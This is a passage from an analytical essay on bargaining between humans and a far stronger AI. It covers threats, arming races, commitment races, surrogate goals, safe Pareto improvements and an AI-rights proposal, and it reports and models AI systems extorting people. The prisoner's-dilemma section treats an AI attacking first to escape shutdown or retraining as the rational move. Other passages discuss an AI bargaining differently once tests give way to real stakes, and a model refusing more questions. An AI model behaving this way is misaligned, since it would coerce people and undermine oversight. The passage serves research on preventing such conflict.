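However, this baseline gives strange results when humans make the proposal. Suppose they tell an AI that they will shut it down unless it does a task. The AI would not exist without humans, so shutting it down leaves it no worse off than if they had been absent, and the proposal counts as an offer rather than a threat. Few people would accept the same reasoning from parents who threatened their adult child.

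Some philosophers define the baseline by rights instead. Alan Wertheimer counts a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be. This fits the slave case well, but it requires us to settle who is entitled to what before we can tell trade from extortion. If an AI and humans disagreed about who owned the sunlight falling on a desert, they would also disagree about whether the AI was trading or extorting when it demanded payment for that sunlight.

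The stronger party may also have created the weaker party's need. The philosopher David Zimmerman describes someone destitute on an island whose only job offer pays barely enough to live on. If the employer also stops people from building boats, Zimmerman considers the offer coercive, because the person could otherwise leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion may lie in blocking the boats rather than in the job offer. If the employer did nothing to cause the situation, Zimmerman would call a very low wage exploitation but not coercion.

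The AI in Mohseni's model has nearly all the bargaining power. If it keeps almost all the gains because it is more patient, it exploits humans without threatening them. But if humans have no better alternative because the AI has taken their land or driven off rival AI systems, its low offer depends on coercion even if it never makes a threat.

The formula for dividing the 100 does not reflect any of this, because it uses only what each side would get if talks failed. But the distinction matters for what humans should refuse. If they rejected every harsh proposal, they would miss useful trades, while accepting anything better than refusal would reward an AI for finding new ways to hurt them.

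### Spending on weapons to get a better deal

If threats improve a side's terms, both sides have a reason to spend resources on them, even when neither expects to fight. Suppose an AI and humans have 100 to divide, and either can spend 10 of it on weapons that raise its leverage by 30. If only the AI does so, 90 is left. The AI gets half of that plus half of its added leverage, or 45 + 15 = 60, and humans get 30. If both do so, the weapons cancel out and each gets 40, half of the remaining 80.

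| | Humans don't arm | Humans arm |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't arm | AI 50, humans 50 | AI 30, humans 60 |
| AI arms | AI 60, humans 30 | AI 40, humans 40 |

Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both end up with 40 instead of 50. They could avoid this with a binding agreement not to arm. *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) points out that without one, both have to arm even if they settle peacefully. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) treats spending on lawsuits in the same way as spending on weapons, because it also changes what each side would get without a settlement.

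How much they spend depends on how strongly the division responds to threats. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study two parties who each have some secure land and also claim a disputed area. Each party divides its labour between making guns and producing goods. More guns give it a better chance of winning a fight, but the two settle instead, using a rule that they know in advance. The paper compares three rules:

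- Split-the-surplus gives both parties the same gain over what they would expect from fighting.
- Equal sacrifice starts from each party's ideal payoff, which is the most it could get while leaving the other just willing to settle. Both then fall short of their ideals by the same amount.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, named after two economists, gives both parties the same fraction of the gain they would make by reaching their ideals.

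With money payoffs like those in the earlier examples, the three rules give the same division. They differ when extra land is worth less to a party the more it already has. Suppose the parties are dividing 100 acres, and each party's payoff is the square root of its acres. Fighting would give the AI a payoff of 6 and humans a payoff of 2. Humans would accept as few as 4 acres, so the AI's ideal is 96 acres, with a payoff of about 9.8. The AI would accept as few as 36 acres, so the humans' ideal is 64 acres, with a payoff of 8.

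| Rule | AI's acres | Humans' acres |
|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 77 | 23 |
| Nash solution | 69 | 31 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 69 | 31 |
| Equal sacrifice | 63 | 37 |

If fighting were worth the same to both sides, every rule would give each of them 50 acres. Because the AI would do better in a fight, it gets 27 acres more than that under split-the-surplus but only 13 more under equal sacrifice.

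For two identical parties, Anbarci and colleagues prove that spending on guns is highest under split-the-surplus, lower under Kalai–Smorodinsky and lowest under equal sacrifice. Each party gets half the disputed land under all three rules, so the extra guns are wasted and both parties are best off under equal sacrifice. Under split-the-surplus, a party that makes more guns gets all the benefit of its stronger claim, but both parties share the loss because the guns reduce what they have to divide.

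The paper leaves the Nash solution out of its proof because it is hard to compare mathematically with the others. In simulations, its effects were most like those of Kalai–Smorodinsky. A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, includes the Nash solution in a model where the two sides can also trade. If the gains from trade are large enough, both sides can go without weapons under at least one of the other two rules compared, split-the-surplus and equal sacrifice, whereas Nash bargaining always leads to some arming.

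Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can be useful even when everyone keeps an army. Diplomats who say that threats have no place in a negotiation may be helping to maintain a rule under which each side gains less from having weapons, so everyone buys fewer of them.

This probably would not work between humans and a much stronger AI. The proof covers only identical parties. In numerical tests with unequal parties, equal sacrifice usually remained best for both, but when the parties differed enough, there was sometimes no rule that both preferred. In the 100-acre example, the AI would lose 14 acres by moving from split-the-surplus to equal sacrifice. It would accept this only if it saved at least that much on weapons, and an AI that could arm cheaply would save very little.

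## When are threats carried out, and can humans protect themselves?

In the earlier example, the AI threatens to do 80 of harm to humans, losing 10 itself, which raises its share of the 100 from 50 to 85. If humans give in, nobody suffers the harm. If the AI knows in advance that they will refuse, it has no reason to make the threat, since it would have to either carry it out and lose the 10 or back down. So neither side ever has to carry out a threat if each knows exactly what the other will do, but in practice they often don't know.

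### Why threats fail

Suppose the AI can bind itself to its threat but isn't sure how humans will respond. It gets 85 if they give in, −10 if they refuse, and 50 if it makes no threat at all. If q is the chance that they give in, the threat is worth making when

85q − 10(1 − q) > 50

which means q must be above about 0.63. If q is 0.8, the AI gets 66 on average. Humans get 15 four times out of five and −80 the fifth time, for an average of −4. Together the two sides average 62, although they could have had 100.

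The AI may also misjudge q. If it thinks humans will give in 80% of the time and they actually do so 10% of the time, it will carry out nine threats out of ten. Humans can't easily correct the mistake by saying they will refuse, because people who planned to give in would say the same.

An AI may also carry out a failed threat so that its later threats are believed. Suppose it faces 20 more towns after the first one refuses, and a successful threat is worth 95 more to it than a failed one. Punishing the first town lowers its payoff by 10. If this makes each of the other towns 2 percentage points more likely to give in, the AI's expected gain is 0.02 × 95 × 20 = 38, so it would carry out the threat even if nothing bound it to do so. But the first town may have a similar reason to refuse, because giving in would teach the AI that threats work. Both can end up in a damaging fight over a small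 demand because of what they expect to bargain over later.

### Committing to incompatible demands

Two parties can end up in conflict by binding themselves to incompatible demands, as Schelling's bargainers by letter can. In the 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes how this could happen between two AIs. Each AI chooses a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. The program can respond to the other AI's program. The model separates the time before and after T, the first moment when both AIs know which program the other has committed to.

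After T, the programs do the bargaining. If their demands are compatible, they split the resource accordingly. If one demands 50% and the other 70%, each side does what its program prescribes for failed talks, such as walking away or fighting. The important decisions therefore come before T, when an AI can commit to a whole program or only part of one, such as never accepting less than 50%. It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other side's commitments. It can also wait while it thinks or develops better ways to commit.

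DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but need time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either finds out that the other has done so.

This can happen even if neither AI is reckless. Suppose they are dividing 100, and each can commit to demanding either 60 or 40. If both demand 60, the resulting conflict leaves each with 0. If both demand 40, they split the 100 evenly. If r is the chance that the other AI demands 60, demanding 60 yields 60(1 − r) on average, while demanding 40 yields 40r + 50(1 − r). Demanding 60 is better if r is below 0.2. If both AIs think there is only a 10% chance that the other will demand 60, both will demand it and get nothing.

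Each AI could demand 60 only if the other has not, but DiGiovanni points out that an AI known to back down in this way gives the other a reason to demand more, so each may prefer to commit unconditionally. An AI may also deliberately block information about the other AI's demands. If the other AI would commit to a high demand only to influence the first, this removes its motive. Blocking information is risky because the other AI can do the same.

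A commenter on the post suggests making the clash less destructive. Suppose both sides want 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share ends up below 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they waste 6% of the resource instead of all of it. The extra destruction discourages the other side from demanding 70% in case the demand succeeds.

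Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, in which each party's choice is the best response to what the other actually does. DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo "equilibrium"* that this is a confusing way to study bargaining between AIs. Two AIs that have never met may be wrong about each other, however clever they are. The model leaves out private information, reputation and the choices of human developers, so it covers only some of the ways threats can fail.

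### Can rare threats cancel the gains from trade?

Even if the parties rarely carry out threats, the damage could outweigh the benefits of bargaining. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill argue this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether groups with different values could reach a very good future by trading. They are optimistic about trade itself. If one group wants a pleasant human society in the Milky Way and another wants as many happy beings as possible, the second group can have the other galaxies, and both get nearly everything they want.

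The same groups could also threaten each other. In the essay's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

The damage done by carrying out threats depends on how much bad things count relative to good ones. Suppose a unit of resources normally produces one unit of good, and 1% of all resources goes into carrying out threats. Then 10,000 units of resources produce 9,900 units of good and 100 units of bad. If good and bad count equally, the threats reduce the total by 2%. If a unit of bad counts as much as 100 units of good, the total is −100, which is worse than if nothing had existed. The second case may be closer to the truth for threats, because a threatener chooses the harm that its victim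 will mind most for the resources used.

It also matters whether value has an upper limit. Suppose that no amount of good can be worth more than 100. People might accept such a limit if they believe that copying a wonderful civilisation across more galaxies doesn't make it much better. The table shows the value of the future when 1% of resources goes into carrying out threats and bad counts as much as good.

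| Resources | Bad subtracted before the limit applies | Limit on good only | Separate limits of 100 on good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 100 | −900 | 0 |

In the first column, extra good can always make up for the bad, so Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future is likely if bad doesn't weigh much more than good. In the second, the future gets worse as civilisation grows, because the bad keeps growing after the good has reached its limit. In the third, a large civilisation reaches both limits and ends up with nothing.

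If value has no limit and bad outcomes count as much as good ones, threats do little damage in this example. But trade is then less promising even without threats, because groups that always want more resources have less to offer each other.

The essay adds that people with good values could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat, because they may be less willing to threaten others. In a summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill writes that threats may be hard to prevent and that the future could be worse than nothing.

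This is a good argument for taking threats seriously, but it doesn't show how likely the bad outcomes are. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the essay just assumes that a small but meaningful fraction of resources goes into carrying out threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have "not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance". They also say that little public writing on threats exists, partly because researchers worry that spreading the ideas could make threats more likely.

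### Refusing all threats

If humans never gave in to threats, and the AI knew this, it would have no reason to make any. In the example with 100 to divide, humans don't need to be completely firm. The AI won't threaten them if it thinks the chance that they would give in is below 63%, because if the threat failed, it would also lose the 50 it could have had from an ordinary deal.

Humans have to be much firmer when the two sides have nothing to trade, so there is no deal to lose. Suppose the AI demands a payment of 35 in return for not doing harm that would cost it 10. The threat is then worth making if q, the probability that humans pay, is above 10/45, or about 0.22. If the harm would cost the AI only 1, the threshold falls to 1/36, so humans would have to refuse more than 97% of the time to make the threat not worthwhile.

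Humans would also have to convince the AI that they would still refuse when the threat was about to be carried out. At that point, giving up 35 would be much better for them than suffering 80 of harm. A government can promise never to give in, but the AI might expect its leaders to change their minds or lose the next election. The AI might also go around the government and threaten individual officials or companies until one gave in.

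A refusal policy is dangerous if the AI has already committed itself to carrying out a threat, because refusing then brings about the harm. The policy also requires humans to recognise a threat, which can be difficult when the two sides disagree about the baseline. And it doesn't stop an AI from taking things when it gains by doing so.

### Committing first

Humans could instead commit to a minimum share before the AI commits to a demand. For example, they might pass a constitutional amendment against accepting less than 30 of the 100. If the AI knew about this rule and believed humans would follow it, it would have to settle for at most 70.

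For this to work, the AI has to learn about the rule before making its own commitment, and believe that humans can't repeal it. It can easily read a public law, but it knows that legislatures change laws. It could bind itself within seconds by modifying its own code, whereas a constitutional amendment might take years. Humans might also be unable to check whether the AI had already committed, so they could pass their law too late without knowing it.

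The size of the minimum also matters. If the two sides are dividing 100 units, a rule against accepting less than 30 is compatible with any AI demand up to 70, but a rule against accepting less than 60 will cause a conflict if the AI has committed to getting at least half.

Humans have one advantage in timing because they train AI systems before those systems are in a position to bargain. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists, as one of several partial commitments, a norm of impartial bargaining in a model specification (a document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave) that outsiders can audit. Anyone can read the specification, but it is much harder to show that the trained system will follow it under pressure. DiGiovanni suggests that tools for examining the inner workings of AI systems might eventually make commitments verifiable. Until then, humans would have to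 rely on how the system had behaved in tests, and it might bargain differently once the stakes were real.

### Laws against extortion

Most societies deal with extortion by punishing it. An AI that gained 35 from its threat would stop threatening if it expected to lose more than 35 in penalties. As with theft in Thompson's models, punishment protects humans only while their government, or other AI systems with an interest in a rule against extortion, can impose the penalties.

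The authorities would also need to prove that a threat took place and identify who made it. This may be difficult if an AI communicates its demands indirectly, for example by letting a town see what happened to its neighbour. Humans could require AI systems to keep records of their negotiations, but would need to know that the records were complete.

A sufficiently strong AI would have to consent to the law, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be both acceptable to everyone and stable. Suppose the AI threatens humans and they give in 80% of the time, so that the AI averages 66 and humans average −4. The AI would reject a ban on threats that left it with only 50, but it would accept one that guaranteed it 67. Humans would be much better off with the remaining 33, but they would have 17 less than if threats had never been possible, so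 the AI would in effect have extorted that 17 once in return for making no more threats.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that very advanced AI could make contracts impossible to break. But an AI might use the same technology to make its threats impossible to withdraw.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to make threats harmless when they fail, not to prevent them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with the example of a businessman, Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers.

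Now suppose Bob gives his agent an additional goal, which is to prevent Alice from burning $100 of her own money. The agent gives this the same weight as preventing her from spending $100 on negative advertisements, so Alice can threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent gives in, Bob still leaves the market, but if it refuses, Alice burns $100 and Bob loses nothing. Preventing the burning is called a surrogate goal because it replaces what Bob really cares about as the target of the threat.

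In the example with 100 to divide, humans would have an AI agent negotiate for them. If the stronger AI threatened to burn 10 of its own resources, the agent would respond exactly as it would to a threat of 80 in harm to humans. If the agent gave in 80% of the time, the stronger AI would still average 66, but humans would average 12 instead of −4, because a failed threat would leave them with 0 instead of −80. Humans would still get much less than the 50 they would get without threats, because the agent would still give in most of the time.

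Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea of surrogate goals to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann that introduced the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea.

If the agent minds ordinary and surrogate threats equally, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless surrogate threat. DiGiovanni would therefore make the agent slightly more responsive to surrogate threats, so that Alice can get the same effect using slightly fewer resources. The agent could instead be made to give in less often to ordinary threats. But Oesterheld and colleagues warn that it would then be more likely to refuse a threatener who ignored or didn't understand the surrogate goal, and Bob would suffer the consequences.

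The threatener also has to believe that the agent has the goal. Humans would find this hard to prove about themselves, since a person can't decide to dread burning banknotes as much as an attack on his family. They would have to hand the decision to an AI agent and prove that they couldn't overrule it. If they could, the stronger AI would expect them to refuse whenever it made a harmless threat, so it would go back to harmful ones. To use this defence, humans would have to give up control over some very important decisions to a system that cares about something they don't.

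The humans would also have to avoid raising their demands. If failed talks no longer hurt them, they might tell the agent to demand 60 instead of 50. The stronger AI could foresee this and refuse to switch to surrogate threats. DiGiovanni suggests that the agent may have to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that it already cares about the surrogate threats when it chooses its demands.

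Surrogate goals can conflict with other safety measures. A developer might sensibly forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval, but this would also prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks it would add very little risk. However, a misaligned AI might use the exception to justify other changes to its values.

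### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could make language models behave as if they had a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about him if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas.

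The researchers compared four methods:

- Simple prompting explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, so that it responds to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones.
- The three-step method asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten version. Each step is a separate conversation.
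- The fourth method is the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

Because the conversations are separate, the model that makes the final decision never receives the surrogate threat, so it can't refuse on the grounds that the threat is harmless.

The main measure compared a model's chance of giving in to a surrogate threat with its original chance of giving in to the ordinary one. The team estimated these chances from 20 responses per scenario and averaged the squared differences. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning gave the closest match. The three-step method was nearly as close, and simple prompting was much worse.

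The three-step method had the fewest side effects. To check whether the methods had changed how the models responded to burning money in general, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The table shows how much each method changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios when the models could reason before answering.

| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Change when nobody makes a threat |
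|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | Poor | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The change was more than 10% when models using the simple prompt had to answer without reasoning first, and the researchers consider a change that large unacceptable for most uses. Simple prompting also made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4 didn't have this problem. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on test scores.

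Oesterheld and colleagues also had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour for the experiment to work. Some models never gave in to threats, so they would have matched perfectly without any surrogate goal. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers prompted them not to. GPT-3.5, one of the older models, refused so often to rewrite threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

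The experiment shows that fairly simple methods can produce the intended responses in a language model. But the models could only give in or refuse, and no real opponent was trying to exploit them. The models are also old, since the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024. Newer ones might follow the instructions better, or might more easily notice that a surrogate threat is harmless. The experiment also didn't test whether a threatener would believe that the agent had a surrogate goal, and humans would have to convince a stronger AI of this when bargaining with it.

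### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, separated by a sparsely populated desert. Each sends a representative to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army.

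If two countries both raise armies and demand the same desert, they go to war and each gets −3. If both demand it without armies, each gets 1. But a country without an army is vulnerable to one with an army, so by default both will arm. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's proposal, the countries tell their representatives not to raise armies, but to treat an unarmed clash as if it were a war. The representatives then make the same demands as before, but whenever the countries would have gone to war, each now gets 1 instead of −3. The countries don't need to know how often they would have gone to war or agree on who deserves the desert.

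DiGiovanni describes a similar arrangement, in which the parties bargain as usual but settle any conflict with a simulated war. In the earlier example, where the AI would win a fight with probability 0.99, a simulated war raises the humans' expected payoff from −0.04 to 0.01 and the AI's from 0.97 to 0.99. Like Powell's lottery, the arrangement works only if the loser respects the result.

A party might also refuse to take part because it expects the other to demand more once conflict is less harmful, or because the two can't agree on which improvement to use. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton summarise a 2024 result that addresses these problems for parties that are sufficiently transparent to each other. Under certain assumptions, each party has an incentive to use strategies that guarantee it at least as much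 as its least preferred trade would give it.

The assumptions are demanding. DiGiovanni explains that the parties need to verify what each other's programs would have done in other circumstances, because otherwise an offer to limit the damage could invite higher demands. Human governments don't run on programs that an AI can inspect, so humans would again have to bargain through an AI agent. They would also need to verify the stronger AI's program, which they might not understand. The result also assumes that the parties commit independently, which may not hold if the AI can commit first and announce it.

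DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers could rule out these improvements through hasty commitments. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports initial tests of whether current models would make such commitments. The group says it has very limited capacity for this work.

These arrangements also preserve bargaining power, which makes them easier for a strong party to accept but limits how much they can help a weak one. In the example with 100 to divide, the deal humans like least gives the AI all 100 and leaves them with 0. Guaranteeing humans at least the outcome of that deal would protect them from the −80 they would get if the AI carried out its threat, but they could still end up with 0.

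## Will a bargain hold once the AI has become stronger?

A deal that both sides prefer today can fail when one of them becomes stronger, because that side will then want better terms and the other won't be able to refuse. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon uses it to explain why a declining state may start a war while it can still win, even though both sides would have done better to settle. With AI, humans would be the declining side. They might not have to start a war, because for now they can halt the development of more capable systems.

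### Promises and advance payments

Suppose an AI and humans produce 100 units a period, of which the AI gets 70 and humans get 30. If humans halt development, this split continues. If they don't, the later AI will produce 200 units a period and will be strong enough to leave humans only 10. The AI could promise to keep giving them 30, which would still leave it with 170. But once it is stronger, it will gain 20 a period by breaking the promise, and humans will have no way to stop it. If they foresee this, they won't rely on the promise.

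The AI could instead pay humans in advance. With one later period, humans lose 20 by continuing, and the AI can give them 20 now out of the 70 it holds. Humans then get 50 now and 10 later, the same total as if they had halted. The AI gets 50 now and 190 later, which is 100 more than it would get after a halt. With ten later periods, humans lose 200 by continuing. Even if the AI gave them all 70, humans would still be 130 worse off than if they halted. So they halt, and the two sides together miss out on 1,000 of extra output.

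Paying in instalments doesn't help, because humans couldn't punish the stronger AI for skipping the later ones. Even a payment in advance may be worth less than it seems. Humans would want to save most of it for the periods when they get only 10, but the AI could seize their savings. If they spent everything at once to prevent this, they would live well for one period and badly afterwards.

Powell argues that this problem leads to war when shifts in power are large and rapid. If the AI in the example grows slowly, humans who wait one period before halting can still keep 28 a period, those who wait two can keep 26, and so on down to 10. With the first delay, humans lose 2 in each of ten later periods, or 20 in all, which the AI can make up. With the second, they lose 18. The AI never has to give them more than 20 at once, and they never have a reason to halt. If the amount they could keep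 fell suddenly from 30 to 10, the AI would have to give them 200 immediately.

Powell finds the same mechanism behind three kinds of conflict. A declining state may attack before its rival grows too strong, or either side may attack because striking first gives it an advantage. States may also fight over something that would make its owner stronger in later disputes, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Computing power is similar, because an AI might demand it and become stronger by getting it. If humans gave up a tenth of their data centres to settle one dispute, they would have less bargaining power in the next.

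Powell describes another reason to fight, which is that staying on guard uses up resources. If humans had to spend 5 units of resources per period for 30 periods to deter an AI from attacking, they would spend 150 in all. They might prefer a conflict in which they lost 100 units but ended the danger.

### Why AI and humans might go to war

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that two of the usual causes of war, information failures and commitment problems, are especially likely between humans and AI systems roughly as powerful as humans.

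An information failure occurs when the two sides disagree about who would win a war. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and people can't easily tell what is happening inside an AI system. A war with AI would be the first of its kind and fought with new weapons. The two sides might also interpret the same evidence very differently.

Uncertainty about an AI's strength can cause a war that nobody wants. Suppose the prize is 100, and fighting would destroy 20 of it. A weak AI would win half the time, so a fight is worth 40 to it. A strong AI would win 90% of the time, so a fight is worth 72 to it. Humans don't know which one they face. If they offer the AI 72, there is no war and they keep 28. If they offer only 40, they keep 60 when the AI is weak, but a strong AI fights and leaves them with 8 on average. When the two types are equally likely, the lower offer gives humans an average of 34,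 so they are better off making it, even though it leads to war half the time.

If humans knew whether the AI was weak or strong, they could offer it just enough to avoid a fight, and would keep 44 on average. But they can't find out by asking, because a weak AI would claim to be strong.

Goldstein's second cause is a large, rapid shift in power, which makes it hard to compensate the declining side. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, and some abilities appear suddenly. AI systems might also improve themselves, which could make the shift faster.

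The third cause is a lack of focal points, which are obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect. Two states at war may stop at a border, or each may spare the other's cities. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so humans would have nothing similar to spare in return. Even if both sides wanted a limited war, they might not find a limit they could agree on.

One objection is that AI systems have no government and so couldn't organise a war. Goldstein replies that they could vote online, pool digital money and use cyberattacks to punish AI systems that didn't cooperate. They could also fight a civil war as loosely coordinated guerrillas. But the lack of a government would make a settlement harder, because humans would need someone who could sign for the AI systems and make them keep the agreement.

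Goldstein proposes several remedies:

- Humans should measure AI capabilities better and design systems that interpret information as humans do.
- They should cap increases in AI capability.
- They could make AI systems more like human societies, for example by giving them territory.
- They could let AI systems take part in democratic politics, as citizens of existing countries or of a democratic AI state.

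Better measurement would help in the example above, but it can't solve a commitment problem. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it concluded that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. In the same way, an accurate forecast that AI was about to become much stronger could persuade humans to halt it. A cap on capabilities deals with the shift in power directly, but only if it applies to every developer. Territory would give an AI something to lose, but territory with mines and power stations would also make the AI less dependent on humans.

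### The prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose using private law to keep the peace between humans and AI. They start with a game in which each side chooses to attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and the AI attacks by permanently stopping humans from pursuing their goals. A side that ignores the other pursues its own projects.

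| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

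Salib and Goldstein think current law would push humans and AI into this game. An AI system is its owner's property, so the owner may delete or retrain it if its goals differ from the owner's, and has a financial reason to do so. An AI that expected this would have a reason to act first. Threatening it with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects the worst that humans could do to it.

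The numbers also depend on the assumption that whoever attacks first has a large advantage. Without this advantage, the game might have a peaceful outcome. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

One reform would forbid humans to delete AI systems but still let humans force them to work. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But the reform works only if the total to be shared is large enough. If a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split of that amount could give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The AI might also expect humans to withdraw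 the protection later, since treating it better always leaves them worse off.

### How contracts change the game

Humans and AI can't solve the problem by signing a contract not to attack each other, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts. For example, a person might give an AI computing time in exchange for a new vaccine.

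In their example, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each party, and no exchange is worth 1. Without a court, a party that took the other's goods without paying would get 5, so neither would risk trading. If a court made cheats pay damages, cheating would be worth 2, and both would prefer to trade honestly.

One trade is worth far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the relationship, while the parties can repeat a trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001. Once the parties expect enough trades, the game becomes:

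| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The right to make contracts would do AI systems little good unless they could also own property and sue people who damaged them. If they couldn't own property, someone could confiscate whatever they earned. A human could also threaten to delete an AI system unless it worked for them, instead of offering it a trade, if it had no right to sue. Corporations already have all three rights, so the law could grant them to AI systems without deciding whether those systems are conscious.

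Peace isn't guaranteed even in the second game, because attacking is still the best response for a side that expects the other to attack. If trade is worth a total of 6,000 to each side, each should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Larger gains from trade therefore make peace less fragile. Salib and Goldstein add that granting the rights would itself show AI systems that humans intended to cooperate.

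They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But neither group could expect to make the other's work worthless, as an AI might with human work.

### What if the trade is going to end?

The second game depends on how much the parties value future trades. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their simple model, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if the parties discount future trades enough, no number of trades would suffice. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before because it comes later, even an endless series adds up to only 300, far below 5,000. The argument works better if trades are frequent. With yearly discounting of 5%, about 80 trades a year would be enough, and an economy with billions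 of contracts would far exceed this.

A more serious problem is that the trade might have a foreseeable end. Suppose both sides know that human work will be worth something to the AI for 10,000 more trades and nothing after that. When 1,666 trades are left, those trades are worth 4,998 to the AI, less than it would get by attacking. Humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack just before that point, which would give the AI a reason to attack earlier still. Repeating this reasoning can rule out cooperation from the first trade.

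Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires trade with no fixed end. They think humans could remain useful for a long time because of comparative advantage. In practice, nobody would know exactly when human work would lose its value, and this uncertainty could keep cooperation from unravelling. However, an AI might estimate the date better than humans could, in which case only the AI would know when to stop cooperating.

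Salib and Goldstein's proposal doesn't cover AI systems so strong that they "may simply not need anything from humans, nor face any risk" from attacking humans. Salib and Goldstein also expect rights to make little difference for systems that humans can easily control. Rights matter for the wide range of systems in between.

But an AI that starts in this range might use its rights to get out of it, by earning money and spending it on research or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, conflict with such an AI is practically certain, so rights can at worst delay it. A delay could still be very bad for humans if they would have had a chance of winning the earlier conflict.

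Suppose humans would have a 40% chance of winning a fight with the AI today, and giving the AI rights would prevent a fight unless it later became unbeatable. If a fight is otherwise certain, rights make humans safer as long as the AI has more than a 40% chance of never becoming unbeatable. If there is only a 50% chance of a fight without rights, humans already have a 70% chance of staying safe, so rights make them safer only if the AI has more than a 70% chance of never becoming unbeatable. The case for rights therefore depends heavily on how likely conflict would be without them.

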